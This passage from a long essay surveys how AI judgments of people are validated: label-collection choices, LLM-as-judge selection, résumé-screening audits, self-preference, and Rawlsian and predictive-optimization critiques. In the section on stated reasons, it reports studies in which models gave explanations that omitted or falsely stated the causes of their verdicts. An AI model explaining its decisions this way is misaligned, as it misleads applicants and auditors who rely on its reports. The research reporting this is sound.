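Part of the gap could in principle come from errors adding up across features. If people wrongly tick each of three features 10% of the time, an object with none of them will still count as a violation 27% of the time. But people who were judging violations also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often, which this explanation doesn't predict. The researchers ruled out some other explanations. A third group answered the factual questions after hearing the context, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school, and their answers still differed from the verdicts. The order in which people gave their verdict and listed the features made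 no significant difference, nor did asking whether an object complied with the code instead of whether it broke it.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that a skirt counts as short. If the question is only about the skirt, they should answer "short". If wrongly finding a violation is twice as bad as missing one, they should find a violation only above 67%, so they should answer "no violation". The experiment did not measure how bad people thought each mistake would be, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

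The researchers then trained models on each set of answers and tested them against people's direct verdicts. The models trained on factual answers were harsher and less accurate. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching to a larger model improved accuracy by 2.1%, while keeping the small model and training it on direct verdicts improved it by 5.5%.

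A developer who has chosen human verdicts as the standard can't also treat answers to a different question, such as whether a skirt is short, as the correct labels. Someone might defend the harsher models by saying that a dress code should be applied as written and that people who let a short skirt pass are applying it badly, but that means rejecting human verdicts as the standard. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether it is better to settle the facts first or to reach a verdict and then justify it. They note that courts usually don't ask juries to report their findings of fact before deciding on guilt.

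Participants judged clothes, meals, pets and comments, but never a whole person. The researchers also left out features that depend on intention or expert knowledge, although intention often matters when people judge conduct. Turri's *Excuse Validation* describes earlier findings that about half of American adults say no rule was broken when someone breaks one unintentionally and blamelessly. The gap between facts and verdicts might be larger for judgments of people, but this experiment can't show how large.

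### Later findings on wording and harshness

Later studies have mostly examined related effects instead of repeating the experiment. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) presented the same kind of task in five ways. Some people saw a tweet with three options on one screen, "hate speech", "offensive language" or "neither", while others answered separate questions about offensive language and then hate speech. The researchers trained a separate model on the answers from each version and found that the version affected how well the models performed. The layout of the form therefore influences the standard, even when developers ask for the right kind of judgment.

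Language models can now apply rules without special training on labelled examples, and they seem to understand more than the literal wording. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that the models' verdicts depended on both the text of a rule and its purpose, as people's do. Changes to the instructions and the answer scale shifted the verdicts, but they still depended on both text and purpose.

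Language models may still be stricter than people. *The Culture Within* (2026) used two language models to judge whether answers from other models followed a documented cultural norm, and compared their verdicts with 105 human ones. One model disagreed with people 15 times and was stricter in 13 of those cases. The other disagreed 14 times and was stricter in 12. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that language models expected more punishment and intervention than people did after someone broke a social norm. These results are in the same direction as those of Balagopalan and colleagues, but the cause may be different, because neither study tested whether the models had learned their strictness from factual labels.

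### Majority labels

People asked the same question still disagree, but most training methods need one label per case. The usual solution is to ask a few people and keep the majority's answer. This works well when the disagreement comes from accidental mistakes. If three people each judge correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), three language models voted on whether online content broke a platform's policies. The vote caught more violations than a single model, raised fewer false alarms, and came close to the accuracy of one trained human reviewer. The researchers measured accuracy against verdicts settled by subject experts.

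A majority label is less reliable when people are divided about the case itself. Balagopalan and colleagues note that many large data sets have only a handful of labels per item. Suppose 60% of all potential raters would say yes to a case. A random panel of three would still return a majority for no about 35% of the time, so the label depends heavily on who is on the panel. A larger panel removes most of this randomness, but the model still receives the same label as it would if everyone had agreed, with no sign that 40% would say no.

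### When more than one answer is reasonable

A vote also can't show whether the people who said no would have objected to a yes. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study "rating indeterminacy", in which a rater may find more than one answer reasonable. Their raters assess the output of AI systems, for instance whether a summary is fluent or a comment is toxic. Developers increasingly give this work to another language model, called an automated judge, and choose the judge that agrees best with human ratings.

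Most rating tasks use forced choice, so each rater has to pick one answer. The alternative is to let raters select every answer they consider reasonable, which the researchers call a response set. With two possible answers, and leaving out careless mistakes, the two formats are related by

share who pick "yes" when forced = share who accept only "yes" + c × share who accept either

where c is how often people who accept either answer pick "yes". Forced choice reveals only the left side. Infinitely many combinations on the right could have produced it.

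Suppose a company wants an automated judge to find insulting replies from its chatbot. Here is how people and two candidate judges might rate one borderline reply, with each judge rating it many times:

| | Accept only "insulting" | Accept only "not insulting" | Accept either | Say "insulting" when forced | Accept "insulting" at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 30% | 40% | 30% | 70% |
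| Judge A | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Judge B | 30% | 30% | 40% | 70% | 70% |

When forced to choose, people who would accept either answer pick "not insulting", while Judge B picks "insulting". Judge A matches people's forced choices perfectly and Judge B looks poor, so the company would choose A. But suppose the company's policy is to block any reply that at least half of people could reasonably call insulting. People's response sets show that this reply meets that threshold, so the company should block it. Judge B would block it, but Judge A would let it through.

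The conclusion depends on the policy. If the company wanted to block only replies that at least half of people would call insulting, both judges would correctly let this one through. A company therefore has to know how it will use the ratings before it can tell which judge is better.

Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by their method. An earlier version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), shows why the ranking of models can change. When language models rated summaries for fluency, a model that answered "not fluent" would also have accepted "fluent" about 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the model.

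The earlier version also shows a weakness in the evidence, because the researchers had only forced choices from people and had to try a range of assumptions about which other answers people would have accepted. The 31% is the worst case, and the loss for a real group of raters depends on how they handle borderline cases. The remedy takes fairly little work, though. In the experiments, collecting both kinds of rating for just 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item. A developer can also add a "maybe" option and tell raters exactly when to use it.

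Questions that force a single answer can create the same ambiguity in verdicts on people. A referee who has to call a former colleague either "reliable" or "unreliable" may think both words are fair. But allowing several answers does not remove all disagreement. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) asked people to compare two models' decisions on posts that one model had called rude and the other safe. They could choose either decision, both or neither, and still agreed with one another in only 40% of cases.

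### Three targets from the same raters

A developer who wants to preserve disagreement among human judges can train a model to predict it. Suppose an employee sends a sarcastic message about a colleague's work, and 60 out of 100 people say it broke the firm's rule against harassment. The model can learn that 60% of people would say yes, rather than just learning "yes". Researchers call this kind of target a soft label.

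A soft label preserves the minority view, so the model can report 60% for this message and 98% for an open threat. The firm still has to decide whether to discipline the employee, so it needs a threshold, as a court does with a risk score. A 60% label also doesn't show whether most people found the case borderline or two groups were each certain of opposite answers. Developers can't reliably measure the spread of human judgments by asking an existing language model the same question many times, because every model in *Beyond Right and Wrong* gave less varied answers than people did.

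Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed another method, jury learning, in 2022. The model learns to predict how each rater would vote on a message. The developer then chooses the makeup of a jury, for instance how many seats go to people from a group that the message insults. The program fills the seats with raters who fit the description, predicts their votes, and repeats this with other matching raters to find the typical verdict.

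Suppose 40 of the 100 raters have experience of handling harassment complaints, and only 10 of them say the message broke the rule. Of the other 60, 50 say it did. The developer gives nine of 12 seats to the experienced raters and three to the others. The expected number of votes for a violation is

9 × 10/40 + 3 × 50/60 = 2.25 + 2.5 = 4.75

which is fewer than half of the 12. The same 100 answers now support three different targets:

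| Rule for combining answers | What the model learns about the message |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | It broke the rule |
| Spread of ratings | 60% of people would say it broke the rule |
| Jury with nine experienced members | It did not break the rule |

With six seats for each group, the expected vote would be 6.5 out of 12, and the jury would narrowly find a violation. Jury learning therefore requires the developer to state whose judgment counts, whereas with a majority vote this depends on who signed up to rate and is left unstated. It doesn't show that the developer chose well or had the right to choose. It also needs enough ratings from each kind of juror to predict their votes, and these may be hard to get for small groups.

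The best way to summarize raters' judgments depends on why they disagree. A majority vote makes sense if everyone applies the same standard and some make mistakes. If some raters know something relevant that others don't, a jury can give them more weight. When informed people disagree about what counts as harassment, the spread of their judgments is the most accurate summary, but the firm still has to make the decision.

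### Shared prejudice and how people correct it

The main objection to using human judgment as the standard is that raters can all be wrong in the same way. A majority vote doesn't remove a prejudice the raters share, just as averaging more ratings doesn't correct for supervisors who all favour likeable employees.

Research on hate speech gives some evidence of this. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) cites a study by Roussos and Dovidio in which people with more anti-Black prejudice were less inclined to see hate speech against Black people as a hate crime and more inclined to defend it as free speech. The paper also reports that models trained on common data sets label tweets in African-American English as abusive far more often than they should. A model that reproduces such judgments would score well when tested against them, and its developer might conclude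 that the model was fair and accurate.

Balagopalan and colleagues argue that asking people only for facts doesn't get around their prejudices, because factual records can be biased too, as arrest records are. They also doubt that bias explains the leniency they found, since the gap was largest for meals and dogs, where there was little scope for prejudice against protected groups.

A better reply is that people discover such prejudices by using judgment. For example, someone who understood the dialect of a tweet could see that it had been wrongly labelled abusive and explain what it meant, without waiting for a later outcome. On this view, the standard is the verdict people would reach if they had the relevant knowledge, heard objections and gave reasons. The first answers of strangers working quickly are only a rough estimate of that verdict. Courts and universities already work partly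 on this basis. Juries, for instance, deliberate, and in some systems they must be unanimous.

The reply explains how human judgment can be a standard and still be wrong in particular cases, but it gives less reason to expect that deliberation will find the errors. Experts may share a prejudice from their training, and a confident member can lead a panel to the wrong verdict. People can also fit their reasons to a verdict they already favor. Balagopalan and colleagues cite experiments by Keith Holyoak and others in which people with mixed views of the evidence came to see it as supporting the conclusion they were reaching. A written justification lets other people check the reasoning, but it may not be what convinced its author.

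Balagopalan and colleagues propose collecting verdicts under conditions designed to reduce bias, and training on those instead of past decisions. This would cost far more than ordinary labelling. They paid about $24,000 for some 480,000 sets of answers, or five cents each. If three experts who each earn $60 an hour discussed a case for 20 minutes, the verdict would cost $60, and 2,000 verdicts would cost $120,000.

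A developer with less money might send the experts only the cases on which ordinary raters disagreed. That would catch many slips and misunderstandings, but it would miss the prejudices that all the raters share, because those produce agreement. So the experts would also need to see a random sample of the cases on which the raters agreed.

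## Testing judgments when no outcome is available

A developer can catch some of a model's mistakes by checking whether its answers are consistent. This is useful because expert panels are expensive and nobody will ever see how most rejected applicants would have done the job. Suppose a model picks Ana's résumé over Ben's when hers comes first, but picks Ben's when his does. At least one of those answers must be wrong, whoever is better. If the developer tests 100 pairs in both orders and the model's choice changes on 40 of them, at least 40 of the 200 answers are wrong, an error rate of at least 20%. The real rate may be much higher, because the model could be wrong in both orders on the other 60 pairs.

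Changing an irrelevant detail can reveal other mistakes, for instance when a different surname turns a rejection into an interview. Software engineers use the same approach, called metamorphic testing, on programs whose correct output they don't know. They may not know the shortest route between two towns, but if there are no one-way streets, it should be equally long in both directions. If a route planner finds a shorter route one way than the other, it has made a mistake.

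### Résumé pairs with a known answer

Castleman and colleagues based their test of résumé screening on two axioms:

- Strict preference: if one applicant has every relevant qualification that another has, and at least one more, a valid screener prefers the first.
- Indifference: if two applicants have exactly the same relevant qualifications, a valid screener treats them as equal.

They built pairs of résumés to which these axioms apply:

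1. They collected 186 job descriptions in 25 categories from Greenhouse, a recruitment platform, and used a language model to list each job's required and preferred qualifications.
2. For each job, a model wrote a base résumé that met every requirement and had none of the preferred extras.
3. To make unequal pairs, they removed one, two or three required qualifications from the base résumé, or added one, two or three preferred ones.
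4. To make equal pairs, they copied the base résumé, reworded it and gave the two versions different signals of race and gender. Some signals were only names. Others were explicit, such as an award from a professional association for a particular group.

The nine models tested could pick either applicant or abstain. Criterion validity is the share of unequal pairs in which the model picked the stronger applicant, so abstaining on these pairs counts as a mistake. Discriminant validity is the share of equal pairs in which the model abstained. Both terms come from work on construct validity in psychology, although this test uses no recorded outcome.

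| Model | Picked the stronger applicant, one qualification apart | Picked the stronger applicant, three apart | Abstained on equal pairs (software engineers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 75% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 90% |
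| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |

Each range runs from the result on résumés that Claude wrote to the result on those that Gemini wrote. The models did slightly worse on Claude's.

Each measure is hard to interpret without the other. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 96% of equal pairs, but it also abstained on many unequal ones, so the 96% alone doesn't show good judgment. Abstentions made up 94% of its mistakes. They were also the main kind of mistake for every other model except Llama 3.1 8B, which usually erred by picking the weaker applicant. Abstention rates also varied by job. GPT-5 abstained on 98% of equal pairs of software engineers but only 84% of equal pairs of nurse practitioners.

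When the models did choose between equals, they sometimes favored some groups over others. With explicit signals of race and gender, they picked white men over an equally qualified rival in 14% of cases, and members of the other three groups in 22% to 25%. With names alone, they picked members of each of the four groups in 10% to 12% of cases.

Some of the apparent mistakes are debatable. In one pair, the stronger résumé differed by a sentence claiming "technical curiosity and passion" for new internet technologies, and six of the nine models abstained. Many recruiters would ignore that sentence too. In another pair, one applicant had a computer science degree from Harvard and the other listed no education, and seven of eight models abstained. These abstentions seem harder to defend, but the job asked for a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience", so a screener could reasonably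 have thought both applicants qualified.

Castleman and colleagues describe a high score as necessary but not sufficient for validity. Their axioms don't cover the usual case, in which each applicant has something the other lacks. Real résumés are also messier, and criterion validity for software engineers fell by an average of nine percentage points when the researchers adapted résumés that people had posted on Reddit.

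### Newer models and the order of reading

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) used the same method on four newer open models. They made 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, including surgeons, lawyers and software engineers. When the models compared two résumés, the order strongly affected their choices. Nemotron-3-Ultra picked the stronger résumé 58% more often when it came second, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so 45% more often. Both picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. Castleman and colleagues had put each pair in a random order, which stops the order from favouring one side overall but doesn't measure how much it affects individual applicants.

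A company can avoid the problem by asking for a separate score for each résumé. Scores out of 100 also responded to changes in qualifications more reliably than a "shortlist" or "reject" decision did. MiniMax-M3 gave one software engineer's résumé an average score of 72. The score fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when they added three preferred ones, but the model shortlisted all three versions every time it gave a yes-or-no answer. The four models also used the scale differently. The score that best separated a model's own shortlisted applicants from its rejected ones was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so a company that changed models and kept its cut-off could get a very different shortlist.

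All four models are open, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial ones. But they show that a newer model can still fail a test as basic as swapping two documents.

### The same facts in different words

A good screener should judge applicants with the same experience alike, even when they describe it differently. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, tested whether models do this. They took 17 occupations from an American database of job requirements and invented two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified applicants for each. Each applicant's résumé came in five forms: bullet points, a wordier version, continuous paragraphs, AI-polished prose, and text with jumbled lines like those document software can produce. A program rejected any version that had lost a required fact or gained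 a skill, leaving 505 of the 510.

The models scored each résumé separately, so the order of the résumés could not affect the scores. Chen and Xiao then compared the scores of applicants for the same job and checked whether the result changed when both résumés changed form.

| Screener | Scored the stronger applicant higher | Comparisons that changed with the form |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% | 29.6% |
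| Mistral 7B | 64.4% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.1% | 28.5% |
| Keyword matching | 48.8% | 4.0% |

The most accurate model still reversed its choice in nearly three out of ten comparisons when the résumés were rewritten. The keyword program hardly ever did, partly because the rewritten résumés kept many of the key phrases. An employer who tested only for stability would have chosen the keyword program, even though it was no better than chance at identifying the stronger applicant.

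The model switched from one applicant to the other less than 29.6% of the time, because that figure also counts changes from a tie to a narrow lead. A fifth of the comparisons were between applicants at the same level, where a tiny shift in either score can change the result. Some changes corrected an earlier mistake. All the models were small and open, so the figures are weak evidence of how a leading model would behave, but the difference between validity and stability doesn't depend on the model.

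Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, make the same distinction for any AI system that gives verdicts. They define two quantities:

S = share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict stays the same

R = share of relevant edits after which the verdict changes

A judge that gives everyone the same verdict has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Both judges are useless, but the average of S and R is 0.5 for each. The paper proves that any combination of S and R is possible, so even a perfect record on irrelevant edits doesn't show that a judge notices relevant ones. In an experiment on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, seven AI judges were set so that they ignored about 95% of irrelevant edits, and they responded to only 32% of relevant ones. Nobody has shown that the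 figure is similar for judgments of people.

These tests can mislead if an edit changes more than intended. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Cohen, Shani and colleagues (2025) generated modest, normal and boastful versions of the same résumé and described their factual content as identical. But for the boastful version, they instructed the model to inflate job titles and extend the time spent in key roles where plausible. A screener that rated this version higher would have been responding to different factual claims, even though those claims were false.

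### Changing only a name, a group or a dialect

Economists used this kind of test on human employers long before anyone used it on language models. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that fictitious applicants with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks in Boston and Chicago than those with distinctively Black names. In a 2022 study, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points. Early tests of AI screening found gaps in the same direction. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a résumé search system favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of cases.

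More recent models usually show a small gap in the other direction, or none. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested whether 14 models would advance applicants to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, advanced applicants with white-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. Every model from 2024 or later had either no clear gap or one that favoured Black-sounding names, by up to three points. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women. The study's evidence for a reversal is limited because it includes only one model from 2023.

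A small average gap can also hide many individual changes. The gap is

(b − c) ÷ N

where b is the number of pairs in which only the white-sounding name got a yes, c is the number in which only the Black-sounding name did, and N is the number of pairs. For GPT-3.5 Turbo this is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.1%. If b and c had both been 500, the gap would have been zero, but 1,000 decisions would still have differed between two otherwise identical profiles. Each of the later models gave different answers in at least 547 pairs, including the four with no clear gap. To find out how much of this was ordinary instability, a tester could submit each profile twice under the same name.

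Roy and colleagues similarly found that Indian surnames associated with protected castes and tribes made no significant difference to scores on average, but individual scores could differ sharply. After the researchers removed two qualifications from a résumé, one model gave it 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. In other examples, the résumé with the protected surname scored higher instead.

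Testers can also express the same content in Standard American English and in African American English. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported that AI made covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect. Deciding what a screener should ignore is harder with dialect than with names. A surname is irrelevant to any job, but an employer may have good reason to want standard written English from a copy editor, though not from an electrician.

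Tests that simply attach a group label to a résumé do not account for how race and gender are correlated with education, job history and much else in real data. *PopResume* (2026) criticises such tests and offers 60,800 résumés that preserve the correlations found in the American population. Auditors can use them to distinguish differences in an AI's judgments that arise through job-relevant qualifications from those that arise through proxies for race or gender, though someone still has to decide which qualifications are relevant to the job.

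### Bias that appears in realistic settings

A model that passes a name test in a simple setting can fail it in a realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first repeated the usual test, in which the model sees a résumé and an instruction not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With these details, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap grew from two points to 11.

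Karvonen and Marks could not predict which details of a prompt would matter. When the prompt included a description of Meta, the technology company, and asked for only a yes or no answer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of six to nine points. Asking for reasoning first made the gap disappear, but it came back when the instructions also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description caused the gap, but when they deleted it, the gap stayed about the same.

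Later models may behave differently, but the result limits what any audit can establish. An audit that finds no problems applies only to the instructions the auditor used. An employer who adds a paragraph about the company is using a slightly different screening system, which nobody has tested.

### Whether stated reasons reveal the cause

An auditor probably can't replace the swaps by reading a model's explanations, because the explanations can omit or misstate the reasons for its verdicts. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the signal of race or gender changed. Its written reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them. Castleman and colleagues found that when models chose between equally qualified applicants, they sometimes wrote that the two were equal and then gave a false reason for the choice, such as better formatting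 when the formatting was much the same.

A system's explanation of its verdict may be useful because a reader can check whether the facts it cites are in the résumé. But a plausible explanation is weak evidence of what caused the verdict. A swap test gives better evidence because it changes only one detail, such as the name. It doesn't show why the change had an effect, because a name can suggest class or age as well as race.

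Karvonen and Marks got closer to the cause by editing the long lists of numbers that open models use to represent text internally. They averaged these numbers over examples about Black people and over examples about white people, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction representing race. While a model read a résumé, they moved its numbers along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups. They did the same for gender. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every case, and usually below one point.

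This also helped to interpret a harder test, in which the only clue to race was membership of a university's alumni network. The models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. University names also signal prestige, so swapping them could not show on its own whether race caused the gap. But removing the race direction, which the researchers had found using unrelated examples, greatly reduced the gap. This suggests that race was at least part of the cause.

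### Models that prefer their own writing

Many applicants now use a language model to write their résumé, and the employer may use the same model to read it. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. Models wrote a new opening summary for each résumé based on the rest of its text, then chose between their own summary and the person's.

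After adjusting for measurable differences in style and content, Xu and colleagues reported a self-preference of 67% to 82% for the larger models. This figure is the difference between two probabilities. If GPT-4o picks its own summary with probability p and the human one with probability 1 − p, then

p − (1 − p) = 82%, so p = 91%

GPT-4o would choose its own version of an applicant's summary about nine times in ten. In simulated shortlists, applicants who used the employer's model to write the summary were 23% to 60% more likely to get an interview than those who wrote it unaided.

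To check whether the models had simply written better summaries, Xu and colleagues asked 18 people to compare some of the pairs without knowing who had written what. The models favoured their own version even where people thought the human one was better. Comparisons between models gave weaker evidence of self-preference. DeepSeek-V3 leaned towards its own writing, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's to its own. Much of the effect may therefore be a preference for AI prose in general. Telling GPT-4o to ignore who wrote the text reduced its figure from 82% to 61%, and having it vote with two small models that showed little of the bias reduced it to 30%.

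The models in that study saw only the two summaries. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a more realistic setting. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 pairings of a candidate with a job, and nine of them gave the applications scores out of ten. When the scorers saw the CV as well as the letter, self-preference was small. DeepSeek V4 Flash showed the most, at 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially none.

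The scorers did tend to favor the same writers. They gave lower scores to letters from two small models that people can run free on a laptop, and higher scores to letters that were easy to read and stayed close to the wording of the job advertisement. Pagan and colleagues estimated the harm by assigning one writer to the 25 stronger candidates for each job and another to the 25 weaker ones. In the worst pairing, about two of the 25 stronger candidates lost their place because of the choice of writer. About two more would have lost it even if everyone had used the same writer, so using different writers roughly doubled the number of stronger candidates displaced.

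A cover letter used to be some evidence of how well an applicant could write. When a model writes the letter, a screener that rewards good prose is partly rewarding the applicant's choice of software. This effect is easy to measure by keeping the applicant the same, swapping in letters by different writers, and comparing the screener's scores. But such a test can't establish how much good writing should count when applicants write their own letters.

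### A perfectly consistent model with the wrong idea of merit

A model could rank employees for promotion by years of service and count their other qualifications only to break ties. Its rankings would not depend on the order in which employees were presented, or on their names, dialects or how polished their prose was. It would never rank A above B, B above C and C above A. It would also get perfect scores on Castleman and colleagues' two measures. An employee who had everything another had and something more would rank higher, through either longer service or the tie-break, and two employees with identical records would tie.

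A second model, which counts qualifications first and uses years of service to break ties, also passes every test. One employee might have 12 years of service and two of the six skills the new post requires, while another has 11 years and all six. The first model would promote the employee with longer service, and the second would promote the one with more of the required skills. Their identical test results give the employer no reason to trust one model over the other.

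A tester could check whether the first model relies on length of service by changing only the years of service and seeing whether the ranking changes. But a change would reveal a fault only if length of service were irrelevant to merit, which is in dispute. Some employers and unions have agreed that it is relevant, and use seniority to decide who keeps a job in layoffs.

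## Who may set the standard, and when no system should judge

When an employer and a union agree to use seniority, they choose a rule without establishing that long service is merit. An employee who loses out can still ask whether they had the authority to choose that rule and whether they applied it properly. These questions belong to the last of the five standards of correctness, under which a judgment is correct if it follows from a legitimate procedure. The philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) gives the best-known account of when a procedure can make its own result right.

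### Rawls's three kinds of procedure

Rawls asked whether anyone can say what the right result is without referring to the procedure, and whether the procedure is sure to reach it.

- Perfect procedural justice has both a separate standard and a sure method. Several people want equal slices of a cake. If the person who cuts it takes the last slice, that person will cut equal slices to avoid getting a small one.
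- Imperfect procedural justice has a separate standard but no sure method. A criminal trial should convict people only if they committed the offence, yet a court can follow every rule and convict an innocent person.
- Pure procedural justice has no separate standard. If gamblers freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, then however the money ends up, the result is fair.

In the pure case, people must actually carry out the procedure. A gambler can't take someone's money on the ground that he might have won it in a fair game, and an employer can't defend a rejection by saying that a fair panel might have made the same decision.

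Rawls also described a mixed case, which he called quasi-pure. His principles of justice rule out some laws but leave a range of acceptable ones. Any law within that range is just if a legislature with the authority to pass it has done so.

Bail is mostly a case of imperfect procedural justice. Whether a defendant would offend if released doesn't depend on how the court decides, so a flawless hearing can still reach the wrong answer. The risk threshold for detention does depend partly on procedure. Jailing everyone with a 1% risk would be indefensible, and so would releasing everyone with a 99% risk, but reasonable people can defend many thresholds in between. Within that range, the right threshold is the one that a legislature or court has properly set. A developer who decides which scores count as "high risk" may be making that choice without the authority to do so.

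Hiring is closer to the quasi-pure case. A screener who prefers an applicant with strictly fewer relevant qualifications has made a mistake, whatever procedure the screener followed. But suppose a hospital panel decides, before reading any applications, to count night-shift experience double. A rejected nurse could fairly complain if the panel miscounted her years or changed the weights after seeing the names, but she could not show that the true weight was one and a half.

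A procedure can settle how a person may be treated, but not what their character is. A licensing board can hold a proper hearing and refuse a taxi driver a licence because it finds him dishonest. The hearing doesn't make him dishonest, though, and later evidence could show that the board was wrong. The babysitter has no such board. The parent is entitled to decide whom to trust with the children, and a chatbot that calls the babysitter untrustworthy doesn't gain that authority by using the same method for everyone.

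A fair procedure isn't always enough, even when people disagree about the standard. The philosopher David Estlund has pointed out that if only fairness mattered in politics, people could settle disputes by tossing a coin. Few patients would want a hospital to choose its surgeons by coin toss, because they expect it to weigh reasons as well as treat applicants equally. This is why the limits on the acceptable range matter.

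### The case against predictive optimization

Instead of arguing about who should set the standard, developers often choose an outcome and train a model to predict it. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that this approach usually fails on its own terms. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and using those predictions to make decisions about them.

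A college uses predictive optimization if it predicts each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the highest predictions. Other ways of automating admissions don't meet this definition. Admitting everyone above a certain test score who also has an extracurricular activity requires no machine learning. A model trained to copy the college's admissions officers doesn't predict a future outcome. Ranking high schools by how well their pupils will do at college involves no prediction about individuals.

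Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 possible examples. They studied eight in detail, including COMPAS, HireVue's hiring assessments, Upstart's loan decisions and a tool that flags families for child-welfare investigations. They raised the same seven objections to each.

| Objection | An example from the paper |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, so tutoring would not keep her enrolled |
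| The recorded outcome differs from what people care about | An employee who closes many sales may be rude to customers |
| The training data differ from the place of use | In some areas using one bail tool, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
| The future is hard to predict | A company claimed an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis warnings, but a later study found 0.63, where 0.5 is chance |
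| Technical fixes cannot remove unequal performance between groups | Oregon withdrew a child-welfare tool after critics found racial bias in a similar one |
| Proper appeals use up the time that automation saves | The Dutch government wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, and many could not get wrong data corrected |
| People change their behaviour to suit the system | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given some patients a reason to neglect their kidneys |

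The sepsis figures give the chance that the tool ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who does not.

Across the eight systems and seven objections, Wang and colleagues report concrete evidence in 22 of the 56 combinations and partial or circumstantial evidence in the other 34. For a life insurance tool, all seven entries are partial. They attribute many of the gaps to secretive developers and a lack of published research, which is plausible, but the gaps mean that their general claim depends heavily on their reasoning about how such systems are built. They chose the eight systems for their importance and available documentation, so the sample is not random.

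Wang and colleagues conclude that any such system is "illegitimate by default" unless its developer can answer the objections. At present, outside critics usually have to show that a system does harm. Wang and colleagues would instead require developers and the institutions using their tools to show that it does not, and they offer 27 questions for this purpose. At a minimum, they require a system to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that its developers promised, and they don't rely on a full theory of legitimacy.

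Some uses need more justification than others. Wang and colleagues have little objection to a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday and sends them advertisements. They expect more justification from a government than from a private firm, more when the decision imposes a burden than when it offers an opportunity, and more when the person has no alternative.

### Whether human judges have the same faults

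The obvious reply is that judges and recruiters have these faults too. This reply is strongest against the objection that the future is hard to predict, because formulas usually predict at least as well as experts, as in the New York bail study. When an outcome is hard to predict, that is a reason to doubt whether the decision should depend on a forecast at all, not a reason to prefer a judge's forecast.

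Unequal error rates are a problem for human judges as well as AI systems, because the impossibility theorem also applies to human estimates of risk. Wang and colleagues answer that people can keep debating bias and values while they make decisions, whereas a developer fixes one definition of fairness and applies it to everyone. That may be true of a parole board that discusses its cases, but it is much less true of a recruiter who skims 200 résumés alone.

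People also try to influence human judges. Applicants rehearsed for interviews long before AI, and a published rule for allocating kidneys could create bad incentives without any machine learning. Gaming a widely sold model is more rewarding, though, because a trick that works on one employer's system will work on many others.

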